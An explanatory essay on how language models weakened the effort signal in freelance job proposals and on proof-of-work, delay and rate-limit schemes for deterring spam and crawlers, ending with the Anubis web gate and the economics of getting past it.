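Language models made it possible to test what happens when a signal that once took effort to produce suddenly takes little. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post short online tasks and each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added a tool that let some paying members generate a proposal with one click.

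To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, answer nine questions about it. Five covered the applicant's engagement with the particular job and counted double. The other four covered matters such as grammar and relevant experience. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and a proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no credit for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

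Galdin and Silbert also recorded the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, workers took a minute and a half on average, which was enough to make their proposals informative. Proposals that took longer were better tailored, even when comparing applications by the same worker. Among workers who got the job, those with higher scores were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating, largely because they had put in more time.

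Employers acted as if they knew this. Among the applications they probably looked at, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. When Galdin and Silbert separated the two sets of questions, employers valued the tailoring but showed no clear interest in the general quality of the writing.

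The pattern weakened sharply once language models were widely used. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with later data, most of it from after March 2024.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's AI tool) |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
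| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Does more time spent predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

The later figures on completed jobs come from 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before, but they are precise enough to rule out a link between score and success as strong as the earlier one. The last row suggests that workers who put effort into an application still did better work. But employers could no longer see that effort in the proposal. Among workers who used the platform's AI tool, those who spent more time had lower scores on average.

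Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who would do the job well.

These comparisons cannot show how much of the change in hiring came from the loss of the signal, because language models may also have changed the jobs on offer and the workers' productivity. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. As in Spence's model, effort is easier for able workers. Each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort. The effort produces a noisy score, which the employer uses to estimate the worker's ability.

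They then inferred each worker's ability from how much effort the worker chose to make. The data show how much an extra minute of effort raises the chance of getting a job. If a worker spends that minute even though it helps only a little, effort must come easily to that worker, which they interpreted as high ability. The ability estimates therefore assume Spence's condition and cannot be used to test it, although the five-star ratings give it some independent support.

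By these estimates, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Reputation, country and time of arrival explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers would have little else to judge ability by if proposals became useless.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market with no writing costs and proposals that reveal nothing. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have slightly higher costs of doing the job, so they were at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for workers in the top fifth for both ability and costs.

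The average winning bid fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires, so the two groups' combined gains fell by only 1%. The signal had helped able workers a good deal, but the effort of producing it had offset much of its benefit to the market, as Spence's model would suggest.

These changes in hiring come from a simulation that removes the signal completely. In the real data, employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual effect may have been smaller by then.

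Other studies find that language models help weaker applicants write better letters, but they differ on whether this attracts more interest from employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the AI tool made letters more tailored and employers more likely to get in touch. In *Labor market signals* (2026), lower-quality applicants improved their letters the most but got no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. The two results are compatible if a better letter helps an applicant less as more competitors use a language model.

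Making a signal easier to produce does not necessarily make it less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) start from the idea that a signal informs employers when applicants differ in the knowledge and effort they can put into it. Cowgill says in an interview about the work, Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that AI flattens these differences under some conditions and reveals skill more sharply under others. If able applicants also get the most out of a language model, the gap between their cover letters and everyone else's could widen. In the evidence on cover letters so far, however, weaker writers improved the most.

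Employers can replace the letter with something harder for a weak applicant to produce. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the full contract. This takes money and time, so it is practical only for a few applicants per job. But the employer can inspect the delivered work, even if the applicant used a language model to produce it, and no longer has to guess how much effort went into a proposal.

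## How can an agent prove that it spent compute or time?

After ChatGPT was released, employers on Freelancer.com could no longer tell from a proposal how much effort its writer had made. A sender can still show one kind of effort by attaching a proof of work to its message. This is evidence that the sender did a stated amount of computation, and the recipient can check it quickly. The computation usually serves no other purpose.

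### Pricing functions

The idea goes back to Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. One of the two had returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They did not want to charge money for email, because a note between friends should not cost as much as a postage stamp. Instead, they proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every message. They called the function that gives the answer a pricing function. If x is the puzzle and f(x) the answer, f has to meet three requirements:

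- Computing f(x) is moderately hard. Someone writing a single letter can spare the time, but someone sending a million letters can't.
- Checking an answer is easy. In Dwork and Naor's example, a computer takes 10 seconds to find the answer and 0.01 seconds to check it.
- Solving many puzzles together saves nothing. A thousand answers cost about a thousand times as much as one.

The simplest puzzle in "Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. For example, to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, a computer can raise 13 to the sixth power and divide by 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. Checking this answer takes one multiplication, since 6 × 6 = 36, which is 13 more than 23. If a 1,024-bit prime replaces 23, every known method of finding the root takes about 1,000 multiplications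 or more, while checking still takes one.

The third requirement rules out some puzzles that look hard. Suppose the sender must pick numbers from a fixed list of 40 that add up to a given total. There are about a trillion possible selections, but a bulk mailer can compute and store the roughly one billion sums that 30 of the numbers can produce. Each new puzzle then takes only about a thousand lookups, so the millionth letter takes far less computation than the first. Dwork and Naor warn against puzzles of this type.

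Some bulk mail is welcome, such as a conference's call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore describe an optional shortcut, a secret that makes the puzzle easy for whoever holds it. A pricing authority keeps the secret and may share it with others it trusts. The conference pays the authority a fee, and the authority computes the answers for all the letters. Because the fee is meant to deter junk mail, not to cover costs, the authority could give the money to the recipients. Recipients can also exempt their regular correspondents from the puzzle.

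One of their designs gets its shortcut from a deliberately weak digital signature. The authority signs each message with its secret key, which takes about k multiplications. Everyone else has to forge the signature by trial and error, which takes about 2^k attempts, or 1,024 at the suggested k = 10.

### Hashcash, step by step

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler puzzle with no shortcut for anyone. Back had proposed it in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work. He considers a shortcut a disadvantage when its holder has a reason to cheat. For example, a website that advertisers pay per visit could use the shortcut to fake visits.

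Hashcash relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text changes the result unpredictably, so the only practical way to get a result of a certain kind is to keep trying. A selling agent that wants to write to a buying agent proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a line of text containing the buying agent's address, the date and a random value. The random value prevents two senders from producing the same stamp.
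2. It adds a counter, starting at 0, and computes the hash of the whole line.
3. If the hash begins with at least k zero bits, the line is a valid stamp. If not, the selling agent raises the counter by one and tries again.
4. It sends the stamp along with its message.
5. The buying agent checks the address and the date, computes the hash once, and looks for the stamp in its record of used stamps. If the stamp is valid and new, the buying agent adds it to the record and reads the message.

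Each bit of the hash is zero half the time, so an attempt produces the k required zero bits with probability 1/2^k, and the sender needs 2^k attempts on average. Requiring one more zero bit doubles the sender's average work, but the receiver still computes only one hash to check the result.

Some websites now use a puzzle of this kind to guard against automated visitors. In *Anubis*, Ormandy describes solving one in August 2025 with a short program he wrote. The puzzle required 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. His program succeeded when the counter reached 47,224, after 0.017 seconds.

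The number of attempts a stamp takes varies with luck. About 37% of stamps take longer than average, and 5% take more than three times the average. A bulk sender hardly notices, because the variation averages out over thousands of stamps, but a person sending one message may have to wait. Back credits Ari Juels and John Brainard with the remedy of replacing one puzzle with several easier ones. Sixteen puzzles with k = 16 take as much work on average as one with k = 20, but the standard deviation falls from 100% of the average to 25%. The receiver then has to compute sixteen hashes instead of one.

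### What a stamp costs at k = 20

At k = 20, a stamp takes 1,048,576 attempts on average. An Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, computes about 26.8 billion hashes per second with the common function SHA-256. The card's rated power is 575 watts, according to SlashGear's *How Much Power The Nvidia RTX 5090 Can Actually Pull*. US electricity cost 14.36 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in February 2026, as Facilities Dive (2026) reported from government figures. If the card draws its full rated power while hashing, one stamp takes

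1,048,576 ÷ 26.8 billion = 0.000039 seconds,

0.000039 seconds × 575 watts = 0.022 joules, and

0.022 ÷ 3,600,000 × 14.36 = 0.00000009 cents.

One dollar of electricity therefore pays for about 1.1 billion stamps. Including the card's $1,999 launch price, spread over three years of constant use, roughly doubles the cost per stamp. At $10 per million text tokens, writing a 300-token offer costs 0.3 cents, over three million times as much as the electricity for its stamp. A sender paying that much for text wouldn't notice the cost of the stamp unless k were far higher.

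A slow machine takes much longer to compute a stamp. Ormandy measured about 2.1 million SHA-256 hashes per second on a small virtual machine that Google offers for free. At that speed, a stamp takes half a second.

The chips that run large language models have no special advantage at computing hashes. *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes a comparison by Specops researchers in which the RTX 5090 computed hashes faster than two far more expensive data-centre chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X.

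### Why the recipient and the date belong in the stamp

If the hashed line includes the recipient's address, the stamp is valid only for that recipient, because replacing the address changes the hash and the sender has to redo the work. If a stamp contained only a random value, a selling agent could make one and attach it to 10,000 offers. Each buying agent would search its own record, find no earlier use and accept the stamp, so the seller would do only a ten-thousandth of the intended work per offer.

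Dating each stamp lets the receiver keep a shorter record of used stamps. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003), the receiver might reject any stamp more than a week old, so it can delete older entries. Without a working record, a sender can reuse one solution many times. Ormandy resubmitted his solution the next day and got a new pass to the website, valid for another week. The program's maintainer fixed the fault within minutes of his report.

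But dating stamps does not stop senders from making them in advance. Back describes an attacker that spends a year making stamps, all dated for the same day, and then uses them to overload the receiver. Even the free virtual computer, at two stamps per second, could collect 63 million in a year. To limit this, the stamp could include a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

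Alternatively, the receiver can send a fresh random challenge when the sender makes contact. This doesn't work for ordinary email, where the sender and receiver have no direct connection, but it could work for two agents that exchange messages live. The receiver could also raise the puzzle's difficulty, k, when it is busy and stop requiring the puzzle when it is idle.

Dwork and Naor's original scheme also includes the message text in the puzzle, which ties the proof to those exact words. Dwork and colleagues later noted that this causes difficulties in real mail systems, and that the recipient's address, the date and a random value can replace the text.

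### Puzzles that depend on memory

A puzzle that takes an RTX 5090 one second would take the free virtual computer about three and a half hours. The gap was smaller in 2003 but already a problem. *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions* (Abadi et al., 2003) points out that a hashing puzzle may be too easy for abusers with fast machines, too slow for honest users with old ones, or both. The paper explores coauthor Mike Burrows's suggestion to make the sender fetch many scattered numbers from memory, because memory access times vary much less between computers than processor speeds do.

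Dwork and colleagues found that a fast enough processor could recompute the numbers in the first design instead of fetching them, which would again make the puzzle depend on processor speed. They replaced the computed numbers with a fixed table of about four million truly random ones, which no formula can reproduce. The table takes up 16 megabytes, twice the size of the largest caches they allowed for. A cache is a small store next to the processor, which can read it about 100 times faster than main memory.

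To solve the puzzle, the sender starts at a place in the table that depends on the message, the recipient and the date. Each number it reads helps determine where it looks next, so it can't fetch the numbers in advance. After 2,048 steps, it hashes the result. If the hash ends in enough zero bits, that path is the proof. Otherwise, the sender tries a new path. If the hash must end in 15 zero bits, the sender needs 32,768 paths on average, while the receiver retraces only the successful one. Dwork and colleagues found that solving took 15,000 to 26,000 times as long as checking. They also showed how a receiver without the table, such as a phone, could check a proof if the sender attached a few extra kilobytes.

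They timed both kinds of puzzle on ten machines. The table gives average times for four of the machines, with Hashcash set to 22 zero bits.

| Machine | Hashcash | Memory-bound puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 3.06 GHz | 4.4 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Desktop, 1 GHz | 11.9 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Old laptop, 266 MHz | 45 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Television set-top box, 233 MHz | 192 seconds | 42 seconds |

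The slowest machine took 43 times as long as the fastest to solve the Hashcash puzzle, but only four to five times as long to solve the memory-bound one.

That result held for 2003 hardware. Dwork and colleagues found in simulations that a cheating sender gains little from its cache unless the cache is nearly as large as the table, and they expected to replace the table when caches grew. Desktop processors with 32 megabytes of cache are now common, and the original table would easily fit in that much cache.

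A larger table would restore the original condition, but people can also build hardware for a particular puzzle. The cryptocurrency Litecoin adopted a memory-intensive puzzle called scrypt so that ordinary computers could compete. Its users still moved to graphics cards and then to specialized chips, as Bitcoin's users had done with a puzzle based on Hashcash.

Equal speed across machines may not be desirable. If a $100 device solves puzzles as fast as a $2,000 workstation, a spammer can buy twenty devices for the price of the workstation and send twenty times as many messages. Dwork and colleagues raise this objection to their own design and suggest that people with weak machines could instead subscribe to a service that solves the puzzles for them. In an email that Stewart quotes in *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project* (2003), Back discussed a related concern that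 attackers might be able to build special hardware for memory-bound puzzles more cheaply than for hashing.

### Proving that time has passed

A sender with 1,000 processors can divide the attempts at a Hashcash stamp among them and finish about 1,000 times faster. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines a puzzle that prevents this speedup. A verifiable delay function takes a chosen number of steps that a computer must carry out one after another, so extra processors hardly shorten the computation. Anyone can check the answer quickly, and only one answer for each input will pass the check.

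Repeated squaring shows how a computation can force its steps to be done in order. The computation starts with 2, and each step squares the last result and keeps the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and the tenth is 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a way to reach the last result much faster than by computing the ones before it, unless they know the factors of the divisor. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that ten squarings of 2 give the same remainder as 2⁴, and get 16 directly.

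Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner had already used this method in their time-lock puzzles, but the checker needs the secret factors. Another old method is to hash a text, hash the result, and repeat billions of times. It needs no secret, but the checker has to repeat the entire computation. Boneh and colleagues gave the first constructions that can be checked without a secret and in time that grows far more slowly than t. *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) gives a construction in which the answer and its proof are each a single element of a mathematical group, and checking them is very fast.

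Boneh and colleagues describe one use, a public lottery that draws its random numbers from closing stock prices. A trader could try to influence the draw with last-second trades. If computing the result from the prices takes an hour, the market will close before the trader can find out which trades would help.

For spam, the number of messages matters more than the speed of any one of them. Suppose a sender has 1,000 processors, and one processor needs a second to prepare either kind of proof.

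| Puzzle | First message ready after | Messages per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hashcash | About 0.001 seconds | About 1,000 |
| Verifiable delay function | 1 second | 1,000 |

The delay function delays a sender's first message but doesn't reduce how many it can send per hour after that, because each of its processors can work on a different message. Back made the same argument in 2002 about puzzles that a sender cannot divide among machines. An attacker that controls many computers can give each one a whole puzzle. He concluded that such puzzles offer little extra protection against distributed attacks and recommended the simpler Hashcash.

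The receiver could require each new puzzle to start from the answer to the sender's previous one, so that each address could solve only one puzzle at a time. A sender with 1,000 addresses could still solve 1,000 puzzles at once, so the limit would depend on how well the receiver can tell which addresses belong to the same sender.

How well a delay function works also depends on how much faster an attacker's hardware is than an honest sender's. If it is ten times as fast, a delay that takes the attacker one second takes the honest sender ten. Boneh and colleagues consider a tenfold advantage acceptable for a lottery, whose organizers can choose a longer delay. It is harder to accept when every sender must wait before every message.

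### Waiting without computing

A platform that carries all the messages can hold each one for a minute before delivering it, which is cheaper than requiring a one-minute verifiable delay function. The platform needs only a clock, and the sender's processor can do other work or switch off in the meantime. Computing the delay function would keep a processor core busy for the whole minute. If the core draws 10 watts, each proof uses 600 joules, which costs about 0.002 cents. A delay function is useful when the receiver has no such platform to rely on, because the sender can prove the delay to someone who did not observe it.

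How much a required wait deters a sender depends on what the sender loses by being late. If a buying agent closes its request for bids after ten minutes, a one-hour wait shuts out every seller, including those with good products. A bulk mailer with no deadline loses almost nothing, since all its messages can wait at the same time. A wait therefore separates unwanted senders from wanted ones only if the unwanted senders are the impatient ones. A fraudster that expects to lose its account within hours may be impatient in this way, so a platform could deter it by making new accounts wait a day before they write to strangers.

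A fixed rate limit caps how many messages each sender can send over a period, for example one per minute or 1,440 per day. Like waiting, it uses only the small amount of energy needed to keep count. It works however much a sender stands to gain, whereas a fixed price won't stop a sender with enough to gain.

Limiting each seller to one offer stops duplicate offers, which a price alone may not. In the earlier market, where 1,000 sellers compete for a buying agent that reads 100 offers, the best-placed seller could profit from sending a second copy at any price up to about 22 cents. But a limit does not discourage the sellers with the least to gain, so the offers that get read are worth 51 cents each to their senders on average, compared with 67 cents when sending costs 5 cents. A platform could combine the two by allowing each seller one offer and charging 5 cents for it.

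Rate limits and waiting periods for new accounts both depend on knowing who is sending. One party with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 allowances, and Back notes that a single client can easily pose as many clients. Hijacked computers make this even easier because each has its own real network address.

The table compares the methods, with t standing for the number of steps in the delay function.

| Resource | What the receiver learns | How an attacker can get it cheaply | Cost of checking |
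|---|---|---|---|
| Processor work (Hashcash) | The sender made about 2^k attempts on average for this recipient and date | Graphics cards, specialized chips or hijacked computers | One hash and a search of the record of used stamps |
| Memory access (memory-bound puzzle) | The sender made many scattered reads from a large table | A cache big enough for the table, specialized chips or many cheap machines | One path of 2,048 steps, or a few extra kilobytes of proof |
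| Sequential time (verifiable delay function) | The sender's computer carried out t steps in a row | Many delays at once, or a faster processor | A short calculation that grows far more slowly than t |
| Waiting time (enforced by a platform) | The platform held the message for a set time | Many messages waiting at once, or accounts opened in advance | A clock and a stored time for each message or account |
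| Allowance (fixed rate limit) | This account has not exceeded its quota | Many accounts | One counter per account |

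## How hard must a proof-of-work puzzle be to stop spam?

A receiver that asks for proof of work must make the puzzle hard enough that bulk senders spend more on computing than their messages earn, but easy enough that everyone else has the computing time for ordinary correspondence. Twelve years after Dwork and Naor proposed proof of work, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) whether any level of difficulty could meet both conditions for email.

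### What a spammer can afford

Laurie and Clayton estimated that a basic PC in 2004 cost about $500 and lasted about a thousand days, which works out to 50 cents a day. Electricity added 25 cents a day. A spammer who ran 100 machines and wanted to earn $100 a day needed another dollar from each, so each machine had to bring in $1.75 a day.

A day has 86,400 seconds. If the spammer earns r cents per email and each machine must bring in c cents per day, spam stops paying once the puzzle takes longer than

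t = 86,400 × r ÷ c seconds.

Spammers at the time charged advertisers between 0.001 and 0.03 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton judged that prices below 0.005 cents were barely profitable. At 0.005 cents, a 2.5-second puzzle would be enough to stop spam. But they thought puzzles might push the price back up to 0.1 cents, which spammers had charged in the past. At that price, spam would be unprofitable only if each machine could send fewer than 1,750 emails a day, which would require a puzzle of about 50 seconds. A spammer who didn't count their own labour would need to earn only 75 cents a day per machine, so stopping them would require a 115-second puzzle.

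Laurie and Clayton cite a response rate of 0.0023% and conclude that advertisers could pay 0.1 cents per email if they made a profit of $4.35 per sale. The correct figure is $43.48, because at that rate one response takes 43,478 emails. Their examples of valuable sales still cover this cost, though some only narrowly. A mortgage lead was worth $50 and a cellphone sale about $85.

Later measurements of the Storm network suggest that senders of the cheapest kind of spam could have afforded much less. At a gain of $20 per sale, a puzzle taking less than a tenth of a second would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable on rented or purchased machines. Deterring well-targeted messages takes much longer puzzles. The honest chair seller from the first section expects to gain 4 cents per message, so stopping that seller would take a 33-minute puzzle at 2004 machine prices. The fraudster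 who expects 40 cents would keep sending until the puzzle took five and a half hours.

### When the machines are stolen

Like Storm's operators, many spammers in 2004 used machines they had not bought. One list from February of that year included more than two million badly configured machines that would relay traffic for strangers. Viruses had also begun to give outsiders control of infected computers. Laurie and Clayton estimated from one provider's logs that the MyDoom virus alone had infected about 1.1 million machines worldwide.

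Price matters little to spammers who use stolen machines, because someone else pays for the electricity. The second calculation is therefore based on the computing time available on a million stolen machines. In late 2003, people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers sent 32 billion. To hold spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle must limit the million machines to a total of 250 million emails a day, which is 250 per machine, or one every 346 seconds.

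How hard the puzzle must be depends heavily on the target. The best filters of the time already held spam to 6% of legitimate mail, and a puzzle would have needed to take only 58 seconds per email to match them. With ten million stolen machines and the 1% target, the puzzle would need to take 58 minutes.

The theft would also become harder to detect. Outsiders can notice when an infected machine sends thousands of emails. If the machine only solves puzzles for the spammer and gives its owner's programs priority, outsiders and the owner may both fail to notice.

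### How many real senders would be over the limit

Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average machine sent 75 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which is below both limits. To see how far real senders differed from this average, they examined one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, excluding the few whose machines had been exploited, infected or badly configured.

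| Assumption | Limit per machine | Time per email | Senders over the daily limit | Senders over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers pay for machines and earn 0.1 cents per email | 1,750 a day | 50 seconds | 0.13% | 1% |
| Spammers have a million stolen machines, and the target is 1% spam | 250 a day | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

Dividing the daily limits by 24 gives hourly limits of 73 and 11 emails. The hourly limits matter because a spammer's machines run all day, while many people switch on their computer shortly before they write, so their mail would be sent late. At 346 seconds per email, someone who wrote 20 emails in an hour would wait almost two hours for the last one to leave.

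The problem is worse for slow machines. Even with the memory-bound puzzles of the previous section, the slowest machine took about four times as long as the fastest. If the fastest machine takes 346 seconds per email, the slowest takes about 23 minutes and can send about 62 emails a day, fewer than the average sender sends.

Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof of work could not solve the spam problem on its own. They wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between the work honest senders need to do and the work spammers can do for the approach to be plausible. But in their figures, the stricter limit on sending is only about three times what the average machine sends.

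### Easier puzzles for senders with a good record

Both calculations assume that everyone solves the same puzzle. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, kept Laurie and Clayton's figures but dropped that assumption. In their scheme, new senders solve hard puzzles until a spam detector has accepted a certain number of their emails, and then they get easy ones. If the detector flags an email, the sender must solve hard puzzles for the next m emails.

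One simulation used a hard puzzle that took 350 seconds, an easy one that took 10 seconds and a penalty of 14 emails. The detector caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and legitimate senders spent 52.

The second figure can be checked by hand. A legitimate sender faces the hard puzzle if the detector flagged at least one of its last 14 emails, which happens with probability

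1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%.

The average is therefore about 10 + 0.13 × 340 = 55 seconds, close to the simulated 52. Both exceed the 50-second ceiling Liu and Camp set for legitimate senders. After further tests, they recommend a penalty of 10 emails, which lowers the simulated average to 41.5 seconds.

An average also doesn't show that some senders must do more computing than others. With the shorter penalty, a sender whom the detector wrongly flags needs 58 minutes of computing to send their next ten emails, and every newcomer needs the same to send their first ten.

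The scheme tolerates missed spam well. When Liu and Camp tested weaker detectors with a hard puzzle that took 410 seconds, spammers' average puzzle time per email stayed above 346 seconds until the detection rate fell to about a third. Spammers send so many emails that the detector soon catches one, and each catch also makes the puzzles for their next emails harder.

False alarms do much more damage. With puzzles of 350 and 10 seconds and a penalty lasting 10 emails, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail would make honest senders spend an average of about 146 seconds per email. Liu and Camp took their error rates from companies that sell spam filters, and acknowledge that such published rates may be goals as much as measurements.

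If a detector really caught 99% of spam, the puzzle would add little. Deleting the flagged email would cut daily spam from 32 billion emails to 320 million, equal to 1.3% of legitimate mail, which nearly meets Laurie and Clayton's target without any computation by senders. The puzzle's main advantage over deletion is that legitimate email flagged by mistake still arrives, though sending it takes longer. The puzzle also adds more when the detector is mediocre, as long as the detector rarely flags honest senders.

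Any receiver can check a Hashcash stamp without asking anyone else, but this scheme bases the puzzle's difficulty on reputation, so somebody must keep records on senders. Liu and Camp discuss Microsoft's Penny Black project, in which a central server would issue and check tickets for each email, and they warn that its operator would learn who writes to whom. They also assume that everyone adopts the system at once.

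### A gate against AI crawlers

Proof of work never became common for email, but website owners adopted it in 2025 to keep out crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Many of these owners believe that the crawlers collect training text for language models. Crawling resembles spam in that requesting a page takes almost no work, while the site must do the work of producing it. At Duke University Libraries, people make about one request per second to the catalogue of books and media. The catalogue was receiving more than 40 requests per second when bots brought it down.

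The programmer Xe Iaso wrote a gate called Anubis after crawlers overwhelmed a server that held Iaso's code. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reports that people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times by July 2025, six months after its launch. Its users included UNESCO and the GNOME desktop project.

Anubis sits between visitors and a website. When a browser requests a page, Anubis first sends it a short JavaScript program that solves a puzzle much like Hashcash. Once the puzzle is solved, Anubis gives the browser a pass that is valid for a week. As described in Iaso's launch post, *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Anubis challenges only visitors that identify themselves with the word "Mozilla". Ordinary browsers all do this, and most crawlers do too because they imitate browsers.

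Anubis measures difficulty in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so every extra digit makes the puzzle 16 times as hard. The default was 5 at launch and 4 by August 2025. Difficulty 5 is the same as k = 20 in the previous section.

The table gives average solving times for an RTX 5090 graphics card and two browsers. One browser computes 500,000 hashes per second, the rate that Zakaria (2026) assumes in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*. The other is the browser of Ralph (2025), who reported only 2,800 hashes per second and a 40-second wait at difficulty 4 on the Arch Linux wiki.

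| Difficulty | Average attempts | RTX 5090 | Typical browser | Slow browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.000002 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.00004 seconds | 2 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 17 million | 0.0006 seconds | 34 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 41 seconds | 25 days | 12 years |

Loading the gate and then the page adds to these times. Zakaria puts the wait a visitor notices at 1 to 5 seconds for difficulty 4 and 5 to 15 seconds for difficulty 5.

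### What the gate costs a crawler

In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated the cost of getting past every Anubis gate. He had no count of the sites, so he used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in. Passing each site's gate once a week at difficulty 4 takes 11,508 × 65,536 attempts. The free virtual machine from the previous section can make that many in about six minutes, so Ormandy put the weekly cost at about $0.

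His estimate assumes that a crawler gets one pass per site and reuses it all week, but many crawlers don't work that way. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes traffic to the Linux kernel's code archive, which Ryabitsev helps run as the Linux Foundation's director of IT infrastructure. The requests come from millions of home and mobile internet addresses, each of which makes four or five requests and then disappears. The crawlers reach these addresses through residential proxies, which are the subject of *The Threat of Residential Proxies* (Ristić, 2026). Some of these proxies run inside apps on people's televisions.

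A crawler may need a new pass every few requests, but even a new pass for every request would cost little. In August 2026, about 2 million requests a day were getting through the archive's gate at difficulty 5. If each had needed its own solution, a single RTX 5090 could have produced the day's solutions in under two minutes, for about a fifth of a cent in electricity.

Outsiders don't know where the crawlers solve the puzzles. Ryabitsev first imagined television sets doing it, then accepted that the proxies might pass the work to a central group of faster machines. If the television sets do the work, their owners pay for the electricity, as with Laurie and Clayton's stolen machines. If the central machines do it, the crawler's operator pays, but very little.

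Laurie and Clayton worried about honest users whose machines were four times slower than the spammer's, but Zakaria's browser is more than 50,000 times slower than the graphics card. To make a solution cost the card's owner 0.1 cents in electricity, the price in Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, Anubis would have to use difficulty 10, and a typical visitor would then wait 25 days.

In the discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek argues that work requirements suit spam better than crawling. A spammer needs a huge number of attempts for each success, so even a little work per attempt adds up. But a crawler gets a page almost every time it asks, so its p in the break-even rule is close to 1, and the work must cost more than a whole page is worth to deter it.

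That value can be tiny, however. The kernel archive holds 922 near-identical copies of a project with 1.48 million recorded changes, and the crawlers request the same changes from copy after copy, even though they could download the entire history with one command. This suggests that their operators pay almost nothing per request or that nobody is tracking the cost.

### Why traffic fell and came back

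Anubis nevertheless cut traffic sharply at first. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2% of requests to GNOME's code server were passing the challenge. Ryabitsev writes that the bots stopped for a few months at the kernel archive. Anubis could still help a small site in 2026. *Ramblings of a Tampa engineer* (2026) describes installing it after requests to a site for video game statistics jumped from 50,000 to over 4 million a day, and reports that the server load then fell back to a low level.

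The computation probably explains little of this. According to Iaso's launch post, the most common AI scrapers cannot run JavaScript, and the ones that can run it usually lack the newer features Anubis needs. These crawlers would fail even the easiest puzzle. One website owner set Anubis to difficulty 1, which takes 16 attempts on average, and saw requests drop from several hundred thousand a day to about 11. The Russian magazine Xakep (2025) quotes a description on Iaso's site, which says the calculations are there to prove that a visitor can run JavaScript.

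In one case, though, raising the difficulty seems to have helped. When the bots returned to the kernel archive and began solving difficulty 4, Ryabitsev raised it to 5 and got a few more months of peace. The change would barely have slowed a crawler with an efficient solver, but one that ran an ordinary browser for each visit would have needed 16 times as much processor time and might have abandoned pages that took too long. The crawlers may also have left for other reasons. Ryabitsev describes them as arriving in waves, overwhelming a site and moving on until it recovers, and site owners tend to install a gate at the peak of a wave. None of these reports compares the puzzle with a trivial JavaScript test on the same traffic, so we can't tell from them how much the computation contributed.

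In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's challenges (post shared by moelf on Hacker News). Codeberg got relief by blocking the crawlers' address ranges, but this fails when the requests come from millions of homes. By then, another code host, SourceHut, had evaluated Anubis and chosen Go-away, a gate that doesn't use JavaScript challenges (Andy, 2025, *Anubis for Debian Server?*, Debian mailing list).

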